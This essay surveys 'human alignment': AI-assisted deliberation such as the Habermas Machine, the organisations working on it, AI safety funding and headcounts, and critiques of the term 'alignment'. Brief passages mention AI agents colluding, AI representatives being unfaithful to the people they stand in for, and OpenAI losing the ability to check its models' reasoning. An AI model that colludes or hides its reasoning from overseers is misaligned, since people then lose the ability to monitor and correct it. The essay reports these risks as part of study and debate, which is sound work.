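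Weyl and colleagues fear three results if institutions don't adapt. AI could raise output without making most people more secure, because it would reorganise work faster than people could retrain. It could produce text and code faster than people could check them. It could also make governments more powerful without making them more accountable.

The last of these is easiest to see in law. Investigating someone used to take many hours, which discouraged officials from pursuing weak or vindictive cases. AI removes much of that effort, and most of the benefit goes to the executive, which runs the agencies that investigate. Weyl and colleagues want permanent records of government decisions made with AI, free legal models that citizens can use to challenge those decisions, and legislatures with more expertise of their own. The US Congress lost a source of such expertise when it defunded its Office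 of Technology Assessment in 1995.

Their other proposals include digital credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are, and royalties for people whose work trains AI, modeled on the organizations that collect and distribute payments in the music industry. AI companies already estimate how much each source of data improves a model when they decide what to train on, so Weyl and colleagues think the companies could also work out whom to pay.

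Some past efforts to redesign institutions are encouraging. In Taiwan, volunteer programmers helped defuse a political crisis after protesters occupied the legislature in 2014. One of their tools was Pol.is, which lets people vote on short statements and identifies those with support across opposing groups. The government later made this kind of consultation part of its normal work.

India's digital identity system, a more troubling case, helped hundreds of millions of people get access to financial services, but some of the poorest went without food rations and pensions when identity checks failed. Weyl and colleagues chose most of their historical cases because they succeeded, so the cases show what reform can achieve but not how often it works.

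### Testing a machine for finding agreement

Redesigning institutions takes a lot of agreement, which can be slow to reach. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how Americans rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and other members of the public took part, and many praised the resulting formula, but the process took 20 years.

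The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies struggle to combine equality, mass participation and careful discussion. An election provides equality and mass participation. A citizens' assembly, in which a small representative group discusses an issue, provides equality and discussion but leaves almost everyone out.

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to see whether AI could ease this conflict. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

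Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule then used the predicted rankings to choose which drafts to show the group. Members ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the machine produced revised statements for a final vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

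The voting rule can change which statement a group adopts. Suppose four members score a statement 9 out of 10 and the fifth scores it 1, while all five score a blander statement 5. The first statement has the higher average, 7.4 against 5, but the second would win under a rule that protects the least satisfied member. The Habermas Machine counts rankings, so the first would win by four votes to one, and the fifth member would gain nothing by exaggerating. Tessler and colleagues see an advantage in an explicit rule that people can inspect and change.

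To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers gave one person in each of 75 groups some training and a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This lead over amateurs is modest, and professional mediators might have done better. Groups with human mediators also had no chance to criticise and revise the statements.

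The researchers also measured agreement by subtracting the smaller from the larger of the percentages for and against a proposal, so a group split four to one scored 60. Discussion through the machine raised the score by about eight points on average. In a group of five with nobody neutral, one person joining the majority raises it by 40, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share reaching unanimity rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups that only read one another's opinions showed no change.

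The machine's first drafts gave minority opinions a weight of 29 per cent, which matched their share of the group, and its revised statements gave them 36 per cent. The researchers found no sign that political slant in the statements explained how people's views changed. A less scrupulous operator could still train the drafting model to favour one side.

A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 representative UK residents produced similar results. Over three weekly sessions, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert testimony and the machine couldn't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Participants also had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas rival companies or governments would have to keep to what they endorsed.

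Critics object to the goal as well as the evidence. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions alone. He adds that a language model drafted the questions, and that Google benefits if the public sees AI as good for democracy. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related criticism that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues answer that a group statement can describe a lasting disagreement, and that members may endorse it because the process was fair.

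*Habermolt* (2026) points out that although AI can summarise thousands of opinions, participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its solution is to let AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but a representative might not be faithful to the person it stands in for.

There seems to be no completed independent replication of the Habermas Machine study. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, describe a randomised experiment in Finland in spring 2026 with about 400 students. The experiment varies whether students use AI to learn about an issue and whether AI combines their views, so it should help separate the effects of these two uses.

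### Organisations working on this

At least one public deliberation has changed how a developer trained its AI. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) reports that participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the platform Pol.is. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles. This model did as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles in tests of language and mathematics, and showed less social bias.

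Anthropic then adopted one of the public's principles for Claude 3, according to the model's 2024 technical report: that the model should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. This changed a commercial product, but only in a small way, and Anthropic decided which principle to adopt. The Collective Intelligence Project has since run Global Dialogues, which gathers views on AI from people in dozens of countries, and built Weval, a platform where people can write their own tests for AI models.

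The AI Objectives Institute created Talk to the City, an open-source tool that uses language models to sort large numbers of public comments into themes. Takahiro Anno used it in his 2024 campaign for governor of Tokyo. He lost, but later founded Team Mirai, a party that uses AI to turn citizens' comments into policy proposals. Weyl and colleagues describe it as Japan's fastest-growing party.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research, focuses more on AI systems. Its report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. This work would be most useful for the negotiating agents that Edelman and colleagues propose.

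The Meaning Alignment Institute, where Edelman works, coordinates full-stack alignment. Its *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a group of more than 30 researchers. The Full Stack Alignment Task Force, the wider network around the institute, plans to take ideas from basic research through expert agreement and trial projects to broad adoption. So far the institute's clearest results are the moral graph and the theory.

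Reverse alignment is at an earlier stage. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* reports that its founding coalition has 27 members, and that supporters met online on 24 August 2026 to discuss possible pilots for the next 6 to 12 months. Participants complained that people running existing democracy projects know little about one another's work, and that competition for funding can turn collaborators into rivals. They broadly agreed that cities and states were the best places to start.

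### Whether the programme could fail

Supporters of a programme that covers markets, schools, courts and AI assistants can nearly always point to something that is going well. They could blame the market if an AI company harmed its users, or the government if a market reform failed, so they might never have to admit that the programme was wrong.

Edelman and colleagues raise a version of this problem, warning that "sociotechnical alignment", the broader field, could become an umbrella term that gives designers little guidance. They respond by setting a narrower goal, stating what a model of value must do to meet it, and listing research questions for each of the five uses. For example, they ask whether values collected in interviews can reliably guide an AI agent in ways the user would endorse, and an experiment could show that they can't.

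Weyl and colleagues recall that most of the "smart city" coalitions of about a decade ago struggled to deliver, partly because experts from different fields disagreed about what problem they were solving. They call reverse alignment "a portfolio of complementary bets". The comparison is weak because investors can see which bets have lost money, while Weyl and colleagues don't say what result would make them abandon any of their essay's twelve challenges. RadicalxChange's participants asked for future meetings to cover one topic in depth instead.

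Supporters could first test the plan to pay AI companies for improving customers' lives. Researchers could randomly assign customers to assistants whose makers are paid either through subscriptions or for measured benefit, much as the Gujarat experiment compared two ways of paying auditors. A year later, someone other than the companies or the intermediary would have to check on the customers, using measures that nobody had paid the companies to improve. If the two groups were doing equally well, the plan would have failed.

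## Whether this work forms a field, and how many people do it

That trial would need economists to design the payments, engineers to build the assistants, and a funder willing to pay for both. These people would be easier to find if they belonged to one research field. People in a field share a name and a problem, build on one another's methods, publish in the same places, and train newcomers, who can then find jobs and funding. Epidemiology has all of these features, AI alignment has most of them, and human alignment has very few under that name.

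### A shared name and problem

Judging by its use as a tag on LessWrong, the name "human alignment" hasn't caught on. Arel defined the tag in December 2022, and the 44 posts filed under it run from February 2022 to July 2026. Readers have given 26 of them a score of 1 or less, and the highest score is 29. One author wrote four of them in November 2023, including one about a "pinky promise" that stopped a war in the Middle East and another about how Microsoft evaluated its staff. Others discuss uploading minds to computers, the Tao, and how care works in everything from microbes to AI. Going by their titles, only about a third of the posts concern how people behave or organise themselves, and most of the rest are about AI.

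One website's tag can't measure a body of research, because people can do relevant work without using it, as Ostrom did when she studied fisheries. But if the term "human alignment" were bringing economists, lawyers and AI researchers together, signs of this would likely appear on the forum that defined it.

The term "AI alignment" is much better known, but people use it for different problems. *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'* (Grietzer, 2024) lists six: preventing a takeover by AI agents, making AI's reasoning intelligible, getting AI to solve the problems people set it, protecting human agency, teaching AI what people value, and securing good long-term outcomes for society. An engineer who made a coding assistant more reliable would make progress on getting AI to solve the problems people set it, but perhaps none on preventing a takeover.

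*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found a similar division in 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety researchers concentrate on highly capable systems, deception and threats to human survival, while ethics researchers concentrate on present harms such as social bias. Both groups want more work on alignment but disagree about what alignment means. The network linking the researchers was 83.1 per cent "homophilous", meaning that most links stayed within one community. A handful of people accounted for much of the contact between the two communities.

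### Methods, venues and training

AI alignment does better on the test of methods. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) traces the field through 323 dated events. In one line of work, a 2016 paper on safety problems led to a 2017 method for training AI on people's preferences. That method became reinforcement learning from human feedback, now a standard way to train chatbots. Papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and by then it was as much ordinary machine learning as safety research.

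*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study that found no independent verification in any of the alignment papers it coded. A pilot can't establish how common the problem is, but researchers who build on unchecked results can carry any mistakes into their own work.

The older disciplines that study people have a stronger record here. For example, researchers have re-examined Ostrom's design principles and Los Angeles's restaurant grades. Methods move between disciplines less easily. One of the few clear examples of such a move is the work of Hadfield's group, which took a theory of punishment from law and political science and tested related ideas on AI agents.

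AI safety research also has established venues. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the conferences studied accepted 34 AI safety papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers), 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Human alignment seems to have no journal or conference of its own. An economist who finds a better way to pay auditors will probably publish it in an economics journal, which few AI engineers read.

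There are many routes into AI safety, but there seems to be no established course for human alignment that teaches incentives, norms, audits and corporate boards together and applies them to AI developers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists AI safety fellowships, residencies, courses and job boards for people outside the usual universities and companies, and most of the programmes require neither a doctorate nor published research. Some, such as the Longitude DC Intensive, help technical people move into policy. A newcomer to human alignment can do one of these or take a degree in law or economics.

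### Where the money comes from

The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. Coefficient Giving expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

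Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders, using their grant lists, public statements and some guesswork.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
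| Seven smaller funders | About $32m | About $138m |

These figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The true totals are somewhat lower because some funders give to others on the list, and the bulletin counts that money twice. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than the funder's own because it includes a broader fund for catastrophic risks. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is especially uncertain because the foundation hadn't published a list of its AI grants by November. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

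More than half of the expected money comes from one funder, which is a weakness. The field already lost a large donor when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's charitable fund had given AI safety an estimated $32 million that year, and some recipients had to return their grants.

None of these totals separates technical research from governance. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* separates them for 2023, counting $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, but its list of grants is far from complete. It counts about $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026, less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone. Because of these missing grants, its finding that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is uncertain.

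Funders already spend some money on aligning people, though they classify it as AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which rival frontier developers help examine one another's security before a model's release. The nuclear industry has done something similar since 1979. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026 with €50 million, supports work on power concentration and on verifying international agreements. David Althaus, who proposed screening leaders for malevolence, co-founded Macroscopic.

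People who try to restrain AI companies also have to consider who pays them. A watchdog that relied on the OpenAI Foundation for funding would depend on OpenAI's largest charitable owner, much as Gujarat's auditors depended on the factories they inspected. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid such conflicts by donating its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its policy grants can't raise the value of its own investments.

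### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post from September 2025, is the most detailed headcount. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same author estimated 300 for technical work and 100 for non-technical work. Two people who each spend half their work week on safety count as one full-time equivalent.

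The author listed known organisations, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of people for each. The technical list has 50 people at the UK AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The other list includes 50 at the European AI Office and 40 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

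Commenters found errors in both directions. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at over 40. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising as new names were found, and suggested that the current technical count might be 50 to 100 per cent too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people instead of 600. But an employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which is listed as having 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in the comments on another forum).

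The figures are also more than a year old. At the post's estimated growth rates of 21 and 30 per cent a year, there would have been about 730 technical and 650 non-technical workers by September 2026. Funding has grown much faster, so the true numbers may be higher, although organisations can't hire and train researchers as quickly as a donor can double its budget. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote in March that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The people counted in the 2025 estimate would need several flights, but either number is tiny for an industry that spends hundreds of billions of dollars.

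### Who counts as working on alignment

Most of those people aren't trying to work out how to align a superintelligence. In June 2026, two AI safety researchers made this point in *PSA*, a LessWrong post whose title said that "almost nobody" was working on it directly. The exceptions they named were the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, probably a new organisation called Sequent, and some scattered individuals. They wrote that much of the rest of the field tests what models can do, assesses risks, works on policy, or develops ways to control AI systems that may be misaligned. They weren't calling this a mistake, and neither worked on alignment. They later called the original title unnecessarily provocative.

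One commenter replied that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. The commenter counted researchers who study how to supervise AI systems that are hard for people to check, why training carries over to new situations, and what happens inside models. Most of this research uses current models, but the commenter expected many of its lessons to apply to more powerful ones.

The two estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions. Four theory groups in the 2025 headcount, including the Alignment Research Center, had 12 people between them. Counting only people who work on methods meant for any level of capability gives about that many, plus a few in companies and universities. The count rises to hundreds for anyone who thinks researchers can align slightly superhuman systems first and then use them to help align their successors.

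Commenters argued over whether trial and error is enough. Nicolas Appert invented canning about 50 years before germ theory explained it, and engineers built steam engines long before they had thermodynamics. But an error with a superintelligence might leave nobody to try again, whereas an explosion at Alfred Nobel's laboratory killed five people. Those who favour experiments answer that people can't postpone superintelligence indefinitely, so lessons from weaker models may be the best available.

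The post's list was soon out of date. In July, Coefficient Giving announced its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million to help him set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

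### Why nobody has counted human alignment

The AI safety headcount starts with a list of organisations that most people in the field would recognise. Human alignment has no such list, so the total depends almost entirely on who counts as working on it.

A narrow list might contain groups that try to change how AI developers behave, or the institutions around them. Eight of these appear in the 2025 headcount, with about 68 full-time equivalents in total: SaferAI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, the Future of Life Institute, Forethought, the AI Objectives Institute, the AI Futures Project, Encode and the Meaning Alignment Institute. This figure excludes the Midas Project and AVERI, among others, so the real number is probably somewhat over 100.

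Adding everyone in AI policy, governance and advocacy brings the total to about 500, which still leaves out most academics. One commenter on the headcount pointed to a "gigantic literature" on AI governance in the social sciences, whose writers mostly don't work for AI safety organisations.

The number is much larger if the list includes anyone who gets people or organisations to behave well. The United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers. If one in a thousand worked on keeping powerful organisations honest, they would outnumber everyone in the 2025 count of people working on AI safety. The list would also include competition regulators, company auditors, economists who study incentives, and nurses who make sure that surgeons wash their hands.

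Depending on how it is defined, human alignment might employ a hundred people or several million. The smaller number is more useful for someone deciding where to donate or work, because the larger one includes nurses and many lawyers who have no influence over AI developers. The larger number is useful as a reminder that people in other fields may already have studied the problem.

### Whether human alignment needs its own field

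One view is that economics, law and political science already are the field of human alignment. They have journals, university departments and a century or more of results, and they produced the most useful ideas about aligning people, including Becker's theory of punishment and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of bonuses. On this view, a new name would mainly lead people to overlook the old work.

But the old work often needs adapting before it applies to AI, as Carlier and Davidson found with economists' models of delegation. A competition lawyer can't check whether a developer has secretly trained a larger model than it agreed to, and an engineer who can may not know how to write an enforceable agreement. Someone has to combine their expertise, and academic departments rarely reward people for that.

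That is the case for a new field aimed at AI developers. When six companies promised the White House that they would hire their own auditors, people who knew both subjects could have cited the Gujarat experiment and proposed independent funding for the auditors.

Supporters of existing AI governance can reply that about 500 people already do this kind of work. A separate field would compete with them for money and staff, and might become as isolated from them as AI safety is from AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* found that safety research grew rapidly but research on racial harm did not. Of the 3,307 papers on safety and ethics at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety papers, only 30 focused on race. A new field whose funders care mainly about catastrophe could neglect other harms in the same way.

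For now, strengthening AI governance by hiring more economists, auditors and experts on institutions seems better than founding a new field. A shared course, some joint experiments and a few jobs for people trained in two disciplines would bring most of the benefits expected from a new field. If the work outgrew AI governance, the people doing it could name it as a separate field later.

### Whether "alignment" is the wrong word

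Others object to the word "alignment" itself. Grietzer, writing for the AI Objectives Institute, considers but rejects adding an "institutional alignment problem" to the technical one, because the phrase suggests that a good institution gets everyone to carry out a set of values chosen in advance. Grietzer prefers to judge institutions by what people are actually able to do and be, following the "capabilities" approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. For example, a city government would check whether disabled residents can get to work, and wouldn't need them to agree on what makes a good life.

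This is a fair criticism of any definition that requires all of humanity to cooperate towards the same outcomes. It applies less to Hadfield's theory of norms, in which people with different aims follow and enforce the same rules. A commenter on the essay defended broad labels, arguing that "ethics" is more informative than "philosophy" even though it covers both deciding how to allocate organs and asking whether moral claims can be true. Another participant answered that vague labels cause trouble when people don't notice the vagueness, and gave the example of a machine-learning workshop where "alignment" mostly meant doing tasks reliably.

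Nick Couldry, who studies media and technology companies, makes a more political objection in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). He begins with the September 2026 resignations of OpenAI's safety officer David Robinson and the Anthropic developer Jacob Coxon, who had both stopped believing that their companies took the risks to human survival seriously. The same month, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that the company was losing the ability to check its models by reading their reasoning. He still proposed to pace AI's self-improvement instead of stopping it, because it was "the only way to remain at the AI frontier".

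Couldry regards that reasoning as a symptom. He argues that extremely powerful computing will inevitably conflict with human needs, including survival, when companies develop it almost entirely for profit, national competition and efficiency. A better-aligned model wouldn't resolve this conflict, because the companies would still decide what to build and take other people's work to build it.

One reply is that abolishing the profit motive would not solve the technical problem. A state laboratory that trained a model in the same way might find the model's reasoning just as hard to trust. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, but it raced to build nuclear weapons and ran the reactor at Chernobyl. *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) argues that the two kinds of problem should be considered separately. Couldry can answer that he blames national competition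 as well as profit, and that a developer with no investors would find it easier to stop.

Companies sometimes give up revenue for safety. Couldry reports that OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model three weeks after Pachocki's essay. He expected such decisions to become harder as financial pressure grew, for example just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, but Anthropic announced its six-week training delay in the same month as its share sale. A short delay is a small sacrifice, though, and doesn't show what either company would do if safety required it to give up its lead.

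*The Capitalist Alignment Problem* applies the word "alignment" to companies, comparing their pursuit of profit to an imagined AI that turns the Earth into paperclips. The principal–agent model supports this usage because it also starts from a conflict of interest. But the word is misleading when it makes such a conflict sound like a mistake that everyone would be glad to fix. A company that profits from addiction may fully understand its incentives, and will resist anyone who tries to change them.

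In that case outsiders need power as well as good advice. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips criticises people on the left who dismiss the dangers of AI as hype that benefits technology companies. He calls for organised workers and government regulation to confront those dangers together. Workers at AI companies have that kind of power, but they don't always use it for caution. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used it to get Sam Altman reinstated.
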